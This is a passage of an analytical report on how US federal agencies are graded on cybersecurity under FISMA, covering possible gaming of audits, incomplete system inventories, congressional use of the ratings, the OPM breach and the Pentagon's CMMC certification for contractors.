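This is a plausible account of the incentive, but weak evidence of gaming. The official did not describe a particular risk that the agency had neglected. The relevant IG metric measures "to what extent" an agency trains all its users, so one missing person should not decide the level, although a strict auditor might disagree. IGs also did not have to grade that metric in 2025 or 2026.

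An official at the Agency for International Development similarly complained to GAO that FISMA work takes time away from managing the firewall and responding to incidents. The agency was rated effective in 2020, so the complaint was not an excuse for a poor rating.

The requirements can also help security teams get resources they would not otherwise have. An IT official at the Social Security Administration told GAO that the requirements had made it easier to persuade the agency's managers to do more about cybersecurity.

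### Writing policies for the auditor

An agency can write a policy just to show auditors, then ignore it. The maturity scale limits what the agency gains, because a policy that staff do not follow consistently earns only Level 2.

The limit worked at the Small Business Administration in 2025, when auditors rated six of its ten domains at Level 2. FedScoop's *Auditors find problems with SBA’s information security program* reports that officials had canceled the agency's governance, risk and compliance software without replacing it, so staff could not consistently follow some procedures.

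The higher levels require evidence of practice, which an agency can also prepare. General Services Administration officials told GAO that the agency draws up checklists before each audit, based on recurring findings and the FISMA metrics' requirements. It also rates itself in each function and gives its IG the justifications and supporting documents. The agency reached Level 5 in four of the five functions in both 2021 and 2022.

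GAO presented these activities as good practice, and they may be. A checklist that prompts staff to fix a system before the audit makes the system safer. But the rating will overstate the agency's usual security if staff relax once the auditors leave. The self-ratings may also influence the IG, since an auditor who starts from the agency's answer may not look as hard for a different one.

### Leaving systems out

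The best-documented problem is that agencies' lists of their systems are incomplete. Leaving out a badly protected system can raise a rating, because the IG cannot choose it for testing, so its flaws do not count against the agency.

Ransomware attackers hit a Marshals Service system in February 2023 and stole more than 140 gigabytes of data. The system held 15 terabytes of sensitive law enforcement data and personal information, and it was outside the Justice Department's cybersecurity oversight, according to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Information System Inventory Management* (2026). After the attack, the department discovered that the service's leaders had let the system bypass departmental IT governance policies for over a decade.

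The department's rating had not reflected this. For fiscal year 2022, which ended less than five months before the attack, the IG had raised the department from Level 3 to Level 4 in the identify function, which covers knowing what systems an agency has. After the attack, the deputy attorney general ordered every component of the department to certify its inventory. This turned up unrecorded systems at ten of the more than 40 components.

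A system can be listed in the inventory and still get little scrutiny. In November 2025, DOJ's inventory listed 980 unclassified systems and applications, but only 36 percent were marked "FISMA-reportable", and components must do quarterly checks only on those. DOJ OIG wrote that the label also helps define the scope of IG audits. Officials may use their judgment in applying it and do not have to record their reasons.

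They have made mistakes. DOJ OIG checked 21 operational systems and found two that should have been marked reportable but were not. Its sample was not random, so the error rate may not hold for the whole department. But in 2021, during an earlier audit, the office that supports US attorneys re-examined its own systems and identified another 21 that were reportable.

DOJ OIG blamed the poor records on scattered policies and a lack of standards for entering data, which suggests carelessness more than an attempt to improve the rating. The Marshals Service's leaders acted deliberately, but they may have wanted to avoid the department's rules for reasons unrelated to FISMA ratings.

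Two other agencies had similar gaps. In 2020, GAO reviewed 32 systems through which the Department of Housing and Urban Development shared sensitive information, and found that 23 had outside organizations with access that the department had not reported. In its 2024 audit, EPA OIG found 13 systems that were in the EPA's risk and compliance software but missing from its main registry. The EPA's security staff could have found those systems in the software, so the omission looks like poor record-keeping rather than concealment.

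### Closing recommendations on paper

Agencies use plans of action and milestones to track known weaknesses, recording who will fix each one and by when. An agency could mark a weakness as fixed when it is not.

EPA OIG found that the agency's tracking system had no controls to prevent unauthorized changes to key data and did not log them, according to MeriTalk's *EPA Failing to Monitor for Cyber Weaknesses IG Says*. Someone could have altered an entry without the system recording it, though this does not show that anyone did.

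The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also had trouble with its plans. The Treasury's tax watchdog, TIGTA (2023), recommended that the IRS update the cost of each fix when it closes an item. MeriTalk's *TIGTA Clobbers IRS for Slow Work on Security Weaknesses* reports that the IRS failed to review nearly 75 percent of its security weaknesses on time, partly because it was short of staff. These findings suggest slow work and poor records rather than false closures.

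An agency usually cannot close an IG's recommendation on its own. NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Implementation* describes a case in which the commission suggested closing a recommendation about background checks, and the IG's office reviewed the evidence before agreeing. The office confirmed that the commission had set up a process for monitoring the checks, which is weaker than confirming that the process works.

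EPA OIG closed a patching recommendation on similar evidence. In 2023 it had told the EPA to develop and implement a plan for patching a system that holds radiation data. It closed the recommendation in its 2024 audit after verifying that the EPA had a plan for prioritizing and scheduling the patches, but it did not report checking whether staff had installed them. Closures like this are a more realistic concern than outright lies, because the flaw can remain even when everyone acts in good faith.

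An IG reopening a closed recommendation because the fix was not real would be better evidence of gaming. Such cases are hard to find in public reports. Repeat findings are common, but they are poor evidence of gaming, since an agency good at getting findings closed without fixing the problems should have fewer of them.

Some results also repeat because the audit calendar leaves agencies little time to fix problems between audits. An Education Department official told GAO that the department gets its findings in October or November, writes its plan in December, and faces the next audit in February. The EPA's system and software inventories were rated Level 2 in both 2024 and 2025, but the agency's main fixes were not due until October 2025, after the deadline for IGs to file that year's ratings.

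### Raising easy metrics

Because IGs now average metric levels, an agency can offset a weakness that is hard to fix by improving something easier. In 2024 the EPA was at Level 2 for all three of its core inventories (systems, hardware and software). Its other four metrics in the risk management domain were at Level 4, which brought the average to 3.14. EPA OIG rated the domain Level 3 and the whole program Level 4.

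The EPA's inventory problems were substantial. Its software tool listed 1,543 installations with no matching purchase, and 128 purchases, worth about $5.9 million, with no matching installation. Someone who read only the overall rating would not have suspected these problems. But OMB chose the metrics, and there is no sign that the EPA worked on the other four to hide its inventories.

The Small Business Administration's only Level 5 in 2025 was for incident response, an area where it had already reached Level 4 in 2021 and 2022, before IGs began averaging. Under the majority rule of those years, one strong function did little for the overall rating, so the agency probably had other reasons for investing in incident response, and the Level 5 is less suspicious than it first looks.

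### Lobbying over the threshold and the verdict

Agencies lobby openly over how IGs grade them, though OMB has kept the Level 4 threshold that some officials wanted to lower. In December 2022, OMB set up a subcommittee of federal security chiefs to advise it on improving the metrics. OMB officials told GAO that the subcommittee gets many suggestions from agencies.

This gives the people being evaluated a say in the questions. Their influence could make the ratings easier to earn, but it could also make them more accurate, because these people know better than most which questions are outdated.

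Pressure on an individual IG is harder to see. Before filing its 2024 ratings, EPA OIG shared its assessment of each function with the agency and discussed the results. Such meetings let an agency correct factual errors, but they also give it a chance to argue for a higher level. IGs could show the effect by publishing how many levels they changed after these discussions, and in which direction.

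From 2020 to 2022, every verdict that broke OMB's majority rule favored the agency. Successful lobbying could explain this, but so could the reasons IGs gave GAO.

### The raters' own incentives

An accounting firm that evaluates an agency usually works for the IG. This is a safeguard, because the CIO, whose office is being graded, cannot replace a firm that gives bad grades. The IG of the National Labor Relations Board, for example, hired Castro & Company for 2025, according to NLRB OIG's *FY 2025 Final FISMA Audit Report*.

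The firm still has an interest in keeping the contract, and it may profit more from a fixed fee if it tests less. These are inferences from how firms make money, not findings about any FISMA audit. The safeguard is also missing in some cases, such as when CIGIE hired Brown & Company to audit the program of CIGIE's own CIO.

IGs have come under more direct pressure since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that he had fired nearly 20 by June 2026 and that his administration put a hold on CIGIE's funding in 2025. House Republicans have since proposed abolishing CIGIE. *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the bill's supporters cited a GAO finding that CIGIE often missed requirements when it investigated alleged misconduct by IGs.

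The average IG office at a Cabinet department also lost 19 percent of its staff after the end of 2024, according to a Partnership for Public Service study described by Newhouse (2026) in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. Katz and Alms (2026) described canceled reports and deleted web pages in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*.

None of this coverage shows that the dismissals affected FISMA ratings. IGs' offices still published failing results for HHS, NASA and the Small Business Administration for 2025. However, an IG who fears dismissal might be more lenient in a close case, and these few failures don't rule that out.

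Researchers could compare how ratings changed from 2024 to 2025 at agencies that lost their IG and at agencies that did not. OMB changed the metrics for both groups at the same time, so that change alone should not create a difference between them. But each group would be small, and the comparison would miss any pressure that IGs felt across the whole government.

Less testing seems more likely than falsified grades. The White House's fiscal year 2027 budget proposal would cut 85 jobs from the DHS IG's office and end $8.1 million of contracted support, including cybersecurity testing, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. OMB already lets IGs rely on past evaluations, and a short-staffed office has more reason to do so. An agency whose security had declined could then keep its old rating without gaming it.

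### Defenses against gaming

Independent testing is the best defense against gaming, because a policy or a prepared document cannot keep a tester out of a system. But it works less well if the agency can predict what auditors will test. For 2024, EPA OIG asked EPA for a list of its most valuable systems and picked one, the wide area network. The OIG appears to have examined the same network again for 2025. Officials at several agencies also told GAO that auditors pick some large components every year and ask them for the same documents.

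Changing the metrics makes it harder to prepare for particular questions, but agencies have had plenty of warning. OMB published the 2024 questions in February 2023, and most questions now repeat from year to year. Less predictable questions would also make it harder to track an agency's progress over time, which some IGs told GAO they can do when the metrics are stable.

Written justifications help readers spot weak reasoning, but IGs have to comment only on metrics rated below Level 4, where gaming is least likely to have succeeded. Requiring evidence for Level 4 and 5 ratings would help more. Requiring agencies to record why they exempt a system from FISMA reporting would also help more. DOJ OIG recommended this, and the Justice Department accepted the recommendation.

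Collecting data automatically gives staff fewer chances to make the figures look better by hand. DHS's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program gives agencies tools for monitoring their networks. But in 2020 GAO found that the tools at the agencies it examined could not accurately count the hardware on their networks. A tool may also miss a system that nobody has connected to it.

IGs can also compare their findings with the CIO metrics. If a CIO reports that nearly every system requires a second proof of identity and the IG finds many that do not, one of them is wrong. This check fails when both rely on the same incomplete inventory of systems. The Justice Department's submission for April 2025 covered 354 FISMA-reportable systems and only three others. At the EPA, the security chief was supposed to validate the inventory before the agency sent it to OMB, but staff could not show EPA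 OIG that anyone had done so.

### How much is documented

Incomplete inventories are well documented, and so are closures that rest on a plan or a process. Deliberate gaming is mostly inferred from incentives. There is some reason to doubt that it is widespread, because 15 of the 23 large civilian agencies still failed in 2022, though this could also mean that gaming is rarely enough to earn a pass.

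The "effective" ratings deserve more suspicion. Justice in 2022 and the EPA in 2024 both passed with serious gaps in their inventories.

An experiment could show whether agencies prepare for the audit at the expense of everything else. Auditors would announce some of the systems they planned to test and pick others without notice, at random from a list built by scanning the network. If the announced systems were much better protected than similar unannounced ones, part of the agency's rating would reflect preparation for the audit.

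## Have Congress and the public learned anything from the ratings?

A rating informs people only if they notice it, learn something new from it, and change a decision because of it. Congress, the press and the agencies have all noticed the IG ratings, and some readers have learned from them. But it is hard to find a major decision that changed because of a rating, and the clearest changes in federal security came after major breaches.

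The evidence will always be imperfect because lawmakers and managers seldom record why they acted. A hearing held a month after a bad rating might have happened without the rating.

### The House report cards

Members of Congress graded agencies' computer security before the current law existed. In 2000 Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, issued a report card with letter grades. His colleague Tom Davis later took over the report cards and continued them until 2008. After the 2002 act took effect, the graders used the annual reports that agencies and IGs filed under it. The government as a whole got an F in 2001 and 2002, a D+ in 2005 and a C in 2007.

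The report cards drew attention that a long audit would not have, because an F is easy to understand. They contained little new information, since agencies and IGs had already reported the underlying facts, but they made agencies easy to compare.

If the grades changed any decision, it was most likely the decision to pass the 2002 act. Davis sponsored the act, and Congress passed it within weeks of the government's second F. However, the previous law requiring security evaluations was about to expire, so Congress had a reason to act regardless of the grades. The later rise from F to C is weak evidence that security improved, because much of the grade depended on whether agencies had completed required steps such as certifying systems and training staff.

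### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the government's human resources agency. In 2014 it also ran background checks for security clearances, so it held fingerprints and details of people's finances, relationships and health.

OPM's IG had been reporting serious weaknesses in how the agency managed computer security since 2007. In its 2014 evaluation, published that November, the IG reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for a new security authorization were running without one. OPM had no complete list of its servers, databases and network devices, and none of its 47 major applications required staff to log in with a government smart card. The IG recommended that OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, consider shutting down the systems that lacked an authorization. She kept them running and later told Congress that OPM needed them to do its work.

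In June 2015 OPM disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel records on 4.2 million people. In July it disclosed that they had also stolen background-check records on 21.5 million, and Archuleta resigned the next day.

In September 2016, the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published its conclusions, which blamed OPM's leaders for failing to act on years of IG warnings. It argued that basic measures such as smart-card logins could have prevented or limited the thefts. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the majority had paid too little attention to contractors, even though the hackers had used a contractor's login to get in.

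According to the committee's timeline, the hackers copied OPM's background-check files in July and August 2014, before the IG's November evaluation came out. They took the personnel records in December and fingerprint data the following March. Acting on the November evaluation could therefore have stopped only the later thefts, but acting on the IG's earlier reports could have prevented much more.

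OPM's leaders had noticed the warnings and already knew about many of the weaknesses, but decisions changed only after the breach, both at OPM and at other agencies. In June 2015 OMB ordered a 30-day "sprint" to fix basic weaknesses across the government. By the end of July, civilian agencies had raised the share of users with strong login protection from 42 to 72 percent.

The OPM case does not directly test the current ratings, because the IG's warnings predate the maturity scale. But the IG had given OPM written findings and specific recommendations, which were far more informative than the words "not effective", so that verdict alone probably would not have worked better.

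### The FITARA scorecard

In November 2015 the House Oversight Committee began issuing a scorecard on how well agencies carried out the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), a 2014 law about how agencies buy and manage technology. In 2018 the committee added a cybersecurity grade, which combined the IG ratings with agencies' self-reported progress toward White House security targets. An agency could therefore offset a poor IG rating by reporting good progress toward those targets.

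One half of the grade improved much more than the other. According to GAO, 20 of the 23 large civilian agencies reported meeting at least seven of the ten targets in 2020, up from 12 in 2018. Over the same period, the number of agencies that IGs rated effective rose from six to seven.

Some of the difference could be real progress that the IG verdicts were too coarse to show. The targets covered specific tools, such as remote wiping for lost phones, and an agency can install those tools without improving the rest of its program. A scorecard that averages the two measures hides the difference between them, which might be the most useful thing for a member of Congress to ask about.

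### The Senate reports

The Senate used the IGs' work more fully. In June 2019 its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Rob Portman and Tom Carper, published a review of ten years of IG reports on eight agencies. The subcommittee found the same weaknesses year after year. Seven of the eight agencies had failed to protect personal information adequately, and five had no complete list of their technology.

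Congress learned something new in this case. Each finding was already public, but a reader of one year's report could not see that a weakness had lasted for a decade.

In August 2021 Portman and Gary Peters, then the leaders of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, reviewed the same eight agencies again. They found that seven still did not meet FISMA's basic requirements, according to the committee's press release, *Portman*. The exception was the Department of Homeland Security, which passed because of the least reliable of the 2020 verdicts, the one its IG had based on raw scores.

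The 2021 report also gave the large agencies letter grades, with an average of C-. The Washington Times (2021) listed eight agencies that received a D: Commerce, Education, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, NASA, OPM and the Social Security Administration.

These grades closely follow the maturity levels GAO published for 2020. The eight agencies averaged between 2.0 and 2.4 across the five functions, and every other large civilian agency averaged at least 2.6. The average for all 23 was 2.97, just below Level 3, which fits a C-. The committee therefore seems to have converted the IGs' levels into letters without adding a separate judgment about security. The letters were still useful because a D distinguishes OPM from the Justice Department, when both were rated "not effective."

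### What Congress did next

Within two months of the 2021 report, Peters and Portman introduced a bill to reform FISMA. The Senate passed it in March 2022 as part of a larger cybersecurity package. The package's requirement that critical infrastructure companies report attacks became law that month, but its FISMA reforms did not. Members of both chambers introduced a new version in 2023, which also failed to pass before that Congress ended. IGs were still working under the 2014 act in the summer of 2026.

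The bills are evidence that the IGs' findings influenced what a few well-placed members of Congress tried to do. But the SolarWinds intrusion had become public only nine months before the first bill, so the ratings were at most one of several causes. In comments on the 2021 report quoted by CBS News, Portman cited SolarWinds and recent ransomware attacks before complaining that many of the vulnerabilities had gone unfixed for most of a decade.

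President Biden's executive order of May 2021, which told agencies to adopt stronger logins and encrypt their data, also followed SolarWinds. IGs had been reporting weaknesses in both areas for years.

Oversight inside the executive branch did not clearly respond to bad ratings either. OMB and DHS hold review meetings, known as CyberStat, to help agencies improve their security. HSToday's *GAO Uncovers Weaknesses in Federal Information Security* reports that OMB held these meetings with only three agencies in fiscal year 2018, compared with 24 meetings in an earlier year. IGs had found the programs at 18 of the 24 largest agencies ineffective. If OMB focused its attention based on failing ratings, it should have been holding more meetings.

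Congress also had to wait for that year's results. GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2019), published in July, recommended that OMB submit its required report to Congress for fiscal year 2018, which had ended nine months earlier. OMB later did so. GAO also recommended expanding the CyberStat meetings.

### OMB's competing rating

Members of Congress who read OMB's next report, the *FISMA FY 2019 Annual Report to Congress* (2020), could easily have concluded that most agencies were doing well. OMB wrote in the executive summary that 72 agencies had earned an overall rating of "Managing Risk", up from 62 in 2018 and 33 in 2017. The summary did not mention that IGs had rated only five of the 23 large civilian agencies effective, one fewer than the year before.

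The two figures differ partly because they cover different groups. The 72 agencies were out of 96, according to SC Media's *OMB federal agencies reported 8 percent fewer cybersecurity incidents in FY 2019*, and most of the 96 are small.

But group size does not explain most of the conflict, because the two ratings also differ for individual agencies. OMB printed both ratings on a one-page summary for each agency. The table shows the first six large civilian departments in alphabetical order, with the IG's levels for identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

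| Department | OMB's overall risk rating | IG's levels | IG's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agriculture | Managing Risk | 2, 2, 2, 4, 2 | Not effective |
| Commerce | Managing Risk | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Not effective |
| Education | Managing Risk | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | Not effective |
| Energy | At Risk | 3, 3, 2, 3, 2 | Effective |
| Health and Human Services | Managing Risk | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | Not effective |
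| Homeland Security | Managing Risk | 1, 4, 1, 1, 3 | Not effective |

The two ratings conflict at all six agencies. Energy is the only one that its IG rated effective and the only one that OMB did not consider to be managing its risk.

A similar conflict existed two years earlier. Johnson (2018) reported that GAO, drawing largely on IG audits, had found that 17 of the 23 large civilian agencies were not carrying out core security functions effectively, while 13 of the 23 were adequately managing risk across the organization. At least seven agencies must therefore have been in both groups.

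The ratings use different evidence, since OMB and DHS based the risk ratings on the self-reported CIO metrics.

They also set different standards. OMB defined "Managing Risk" as having the required policies, procedures and tools and actively managing risk. An agency can do that without measuring how well its controls work, which Level 4 requires. HHS, at Level 3 in four functions, could reasonably have deserved both labels.

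Commerce is harder to explain this way. Its IG reviewed 12 systems and found that the department had written most of the policies it needed but did not follow them consistently. Such a department should not count as actively managing its risk, so either the CIO metrics did not capture the problem or OMB's standard was too low.

Grant Schneider, then the federal chief information security officer, defended the risk ratings in an interview for Federal News Network's *Agencies seeing more brute force or disruptive cyber attacks than ever before*, saying the improvement showed agencies were focusing on protecting what was most critical. He acknowledged that security tools are "necessary but not sufficient", and that what matters is whether agencies use their information to make decisions. An unnamed industry expert told the outlet that OMB counted many activities without showing how they reduced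 risk.

Independent tests that OMB described in the same report give some support to the IGs' gloomier view. DHS assessed agencies' most valuable systems 71 times in 2019 and recorded 448 findings, or 6.3 per assessment. In 2018, it recorded 356 findings in 61 assessments, or 5.8 each. The increase does not prove that security got worse, because DHS may have picked harder cases in 2019, but it fits poorly with a jump in the number of agencies managing their risk.

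### Some of the published ratings were not ratings

Readers who skipped the summary and went straight to the IG levels could also have been misled. OMB listed CIGIE, the IGs' own council, at Level 1 in all five functions, although nobody had evaluated it that year, according to the text below the ratings. The Denali Commission, the Commission of Fine Arts and the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation also appear at Level 1 because they had no evaluation. A researcher who copied the levels into a spreadsheet would have recorded four unevaluated programs as failing.

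The Barry Goldwater Scholarship and Excellence in Education Foundation had two permanent employees, four computers and two printers. OMB listed it at Level 1 in every function and "At Risk" overall, but the independent assessment called its program effective. Apart from that verdict, the assessment repeats the foundation's description of itself almost word for word. It contains no findings and no indication that anyone independent examined the computers.

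These are tiny agencies, and their ratings matter little for national security. But the errors suggest that few people were checking the figures closely.

### What reached the public

In the trade press, Nextgov's *Government's Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board* (2020) also repeated OMB's more favorable figure of 72 agencies, which the White House had highlighted in a press release. The article described some weaknesses in how agencies oversee contractors but left out the IGs' ratings.

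The ratings got wider coverage when senators turned them into letter grades. CBS News, The Washington Times and The Hill's *Senate report finds major cybersecurity shortcomings among federal agencies* covered the senators' 2021 report. The Washington Times wrote that the IGs had given the agencies a C-, although IGs assign levels, not letter grades. The mistake suggests that some readers first encountered the IG ratings as the Senate's letter grades.

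Trade outlets such as FedScoop and MeriTalk cover individual IG reports, mostly for readers who work in or sell to the government. Ordinary people have less use for these reports. Someone who learns that the Social Security Administration got a D cannot get their retirement benefits elsewhere. They could complain to their representative, but they would not know from the rating what to ask for.

Outside researchers can learn more from the material, sometimes including things that agencies did not intend to publish. For example, the Defense Department's verdict is not public. But for 2018, GAO later counted 17 ineffective programs among the 23 large civilian agencies, while HSToday reported 18 among all 24. The Defense Department is the only agency missing from GAO's count, so its program was apparently ineffective too.

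OMB's 2019 report also includes the IG's objections to the DHS CIO's decision on the Coast Guard's security reports, the decision apparently blacked out of DHS OIG's public version. The IG said that the CIO had not consulted senior leaders or the relevant congressional committees, and that the decision broke the law's reporting requirements. The CIO's office disagreed.

That disclosure identified a decision someone made, the rule it broke and the harm it did, so Congress could have held someone to account. The IG left the Coast Guard out of the next evaluation, so the missing reports no longer counted against DHS, but that did not solve the problem.

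Advocacy groups could use the ratings to press for change, but the ratings have had little visible influence. The Center for Public Integrity's lawsuit against the Federal Election Commission, for example, concerned a technical study, not a FISMA rating. Outside groups may find a technical study more useful because it describes problems that someone could fix.

### What agencies say they gained

The agencies have the most reason to pay attention to the ratings, and they are the most positive about FISMA. Officials at 24 agencies told GAO that FISMA had improved their programs, 14 "to a great extent" and 10 "to a moderate extent". None chose the options for little or no improvement or for a decline.

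Officials at ten agencies said FISMA had given them standard requirements. Officials at the General Services Administration recalled that competing groups used to define good security practice differently. Officials at four agencies valued that FISMA's requirements have the force of law. One of them, at the Labor Department, said this gave the department the authority to put security requirements first. Officials at Housing and Urban Development said the reporting process made different offices talk to each other more about security.

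These answers deserve some weight because they are specific. But the officials were chief information officers and security chiefs describing the success of their own programs to Congress's auditors, and saying that FISMA had achieved nothing might have reflected badly on them. They also couldn't know how their agencies would have done without it.

GAO asked about the law and its reporting process as a whole, so the answers do not show how much the IG's rating contributed. Most of the benefits officials listed, such as common standards and legal authority, would exist without an overall IG rating. Officials at seven agencies wanted fewer independent evaluations, partly to leave more time to fix problems. IGs were divided, and some warned that less oversight could lead to more breaches.

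An agency can also benefit from FISMA and still be rated not effective. IGs gave that rating to 16 of the large civilian agencies for 2020, and officials at all 16 told GAO that the law had improved their programs.

The Department of Agriculture offers better evidence that IG findings change what staff do. For 2019, its CIO's office reported closing more than 1,100 items on its list of known weaknesses, and said that 39 percent of them, or roughly 430, concerned important controls the IG had criticized in earlier FISMA audits. This is still self-reported, and an agency can close an item without fully fixing it. But the IG separately confirmed a significant improvement in the department's incident response, and GAO's figures show its identify and protect functions rising from Level 2 to Level 3 the next year. The department's overall rating was "not effective" in both years.

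HHS's CIO office told OMB that it had focused on improving a different score, the CIO metrics, and HHS met seven of the ten White House targets at the end of 2019, up from five a year earlier. These targets probably influenced the office's priorities more than the IG's verdict did, because an agency could meet them one at a time.

### Years of the same verdict

OMB's report shows that HHS was also rated "not effective" in 2019, which extends its run of such ratings to at least seven years. Its levels for individual security functions have not clearly improved either. Between 2019 and 2025, HHS went from Level 3 to Level 2 for identify and protect, and from Level 2 to Level 3 for recover. OMB changed the questions and the scoring in between, so this does not show that HHS got worse, but there is little sign that repeated failure pushed the department to improve.

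One explanation is that failing has few consequences. GAO found that mostly the same agencies earned effective ratings every year from 2017 to 2020, as one would expect if a bad rating put little pressure on the others. Another is that the people who receive the rating cannot fix the cause. An HHS official told GAO that some of the department's divisions were consistently underfunded, and a CIO cannot solve that without money from the department's leaders or Congress.

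A third explanation is that agencies improve but their verdicts don't change, as happened at Agriculture. GAO's recommendation data suggests that agencies act on specific advice more often than the verdicts imply. GAO had made about 3,800 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and about 880 were still open in January 2022, so agencies had dealt with more than three-quarters of them in some way. However, they may have put off the hardest ones.

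OPM is the most troubling example, because it had more reason to improve than any other agency. Five years after OPM disclosed the breach, its IG still rated its security program "not effective". The program was at Level 1 in the identify function, which covers the equipment inventory that the IG had found incomplete before the breach became public. OPM had made some progress, reaching Level 4 in responding to attacks.

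Researchers could test whether the verdict itself has any effect by comparing agencies that narrowly passed with agencies that narrowly failed. Energy and Treasury, for example, had identical levels in 2020 but opposite verdicts. If a "not effective" rating prompts action, across many such pairs the failing agencies should later ask for more security money, replace more managers or face more hearings. If there is no difference, Congress could drop the verdict and lose little, as long as IGs kept publishing their findings.

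## How are private companies and AI developers graded on security today?

A federal agency can be rated "not effective" for years and carry on much as before. Defense contractors, however, have needed a passing security grade to win some Pentagon contracts since November 2025. No government publishes security grades for AI developers, and most of what outsiders know about how these companies protect their models comes from the companies themselves.

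Existing security grading schemes measure three different things. The Interior Department passwords that its inspector general cracked in 2021 show how widely the results can differ.

| What the scale measures | Example | How Interior's passwords would look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The maturity of a program | FISMA ratings | Staff followed the password policy consistently, which fits Level 3. |
| The presence of listed controls | The Pentagon's certification for contractors | The department had rules on length and complexity, so an auditor could tick that box. |
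| The strength of attacker resisted | RAND's security levels for AI models | A machine costing less than $15,000 cracked 21 percent of the passwords, given the stolen hashes. |

The last kind comes closest to what the public would want to know about an AI developer. It is also the hardest to check, because an auditor can read a policy or look for a control but can only estimate what an attacker could do.

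### The Pentagon's grades for contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the closest case of a government grading private firms. The Pentagon announced it in 2019 to replace a system in which contractors vouched for their own security, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The CMMC covers two kinds of unclassified information: federal contract information, which is ordinary non-public material about a contract, and controlled unclassified information, which is more sensitive and can include engineering drawings.

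The original version, which the Pentagon issued in September 2020, had five levels and combined two of the three kinds of scale. A firm had to put a number of security practices in place and also show that it managed them maturely.

| Original level | Practices required | Maturity required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 | The firm performs the practices. |
| 2 | 72 | It also documents them. |
| 3 | 130 | It also plans and funds them. |
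| 4 | 156 | It also measures how well they work. |
| 5 | 171 | It also standardizes and improves them across the firm. |

The maturity column closely resembles the FISMA scale, including the step up to measurement at Level 4. In November 2021, however, the Pentagon announced that it would drop Levels 2 and 4, along with every maturity requirement. It presented the cut to three levels as a simplification for small and medium-sized businesses, in a release that Defense and Munitions reprinted. Despite its name, the program now grades only listed controls. The final rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), describes the purpose as verifying that contractors have implemented required security measures.

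The table shows the three levels as the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) planned them, based on SecurityWeek and the department's *About CMMC*.

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Planned assessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
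| 3 | The same information, against advanced attackers such as state-backed groups | 134 | A government assessment center, every three years |

At Level 2, a firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the requirement matters, so the score can go as low as −203. A firm with at least 88 points can receive a conditional status if its remaining gaps are minor enough, and it then has 180 days to close them. Unlike an agency under the FISMA average, a firm cannot make up for a missing control by doing better on another one.

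Dropping the maturity requirements left less assurance about the years between assessments. To fill part of that gap, the Pentagon requires a senior official at the firm to affirm every year that it still complies. At Level 2, the firm's status lapses without this affirmation.

### The suspension of outside assessments

Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 began on 10 November 2025, with outside assessments at Level 2 due a year later. The Pentagon expected 37 percent of its suppliers to need Level 2, and nearly all of those (35 percent of suppliers) to need an outside assessor, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

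On 13 July 2026, four months before the deadline, the Pentagon suspended that phase. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and gave a task force 60 days to review the program. SecurityWeek reported that officials also cited a shortage of approved assessors. On 3 September the department told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts and open bids, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

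Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had since outlined short- and medium-term steps. The original deadline passed two weeks later with the suspension still in force. For now, the program can require only self-assessments, though the government still carries out selected assessments.

The cost figures only partly support the decision. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. By those estimates, removing the outside assessor would still leave about two-thirds of the cost. Much of that remainder presumably pays for the security measures, which contracts already required.

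Actual prices may also be lower. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that he had been quoted a total of just under $200,000 for preparation, fixes and the assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is still a large sum for a company of that size. Lattie wanted the Pentagon to mark sensitive information more precisely so that fewer firms would need the certification, and said the task force had reached the same conclusion.

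Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's CIO, made a more basic criticism in September. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, describing an assessment as a check at one point in time. She also complained that CMMC did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient. Both points are fair, but suspending outside assessments solves neither problem. Contractors still have to meet the same 110 requirements, and fewer independent assessors check whether they do.

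Some evidence suggests that self-assessments are unreliable. GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* reports that government assessors have told contractors their real scores were 100 to 150 points below what they had reported. A firm that claimed a perfect 110 and was off by that much would have scored between 10 and −40. The article does not establish how common such errors are, and government assessors may choose firms they already suspect. The Cyber AB told the Pentagon that self-assessment had been tried and had failed, but it authorizes the outside assessors and so has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

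Many contractors are continuing anyway. In a summer 2026 survey by the assessment firm Redspin, 78.2 percent said they were still working toward certification or already had it at Level 2, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells assessments, and firms that care about certification were probably more likely to respond. But the survey suggests that demand from private buyers can keep a government-created grade in use for a while, since only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said the larger contractors they supply had paused their own CMMC requirements.

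### Secrecy and penalties

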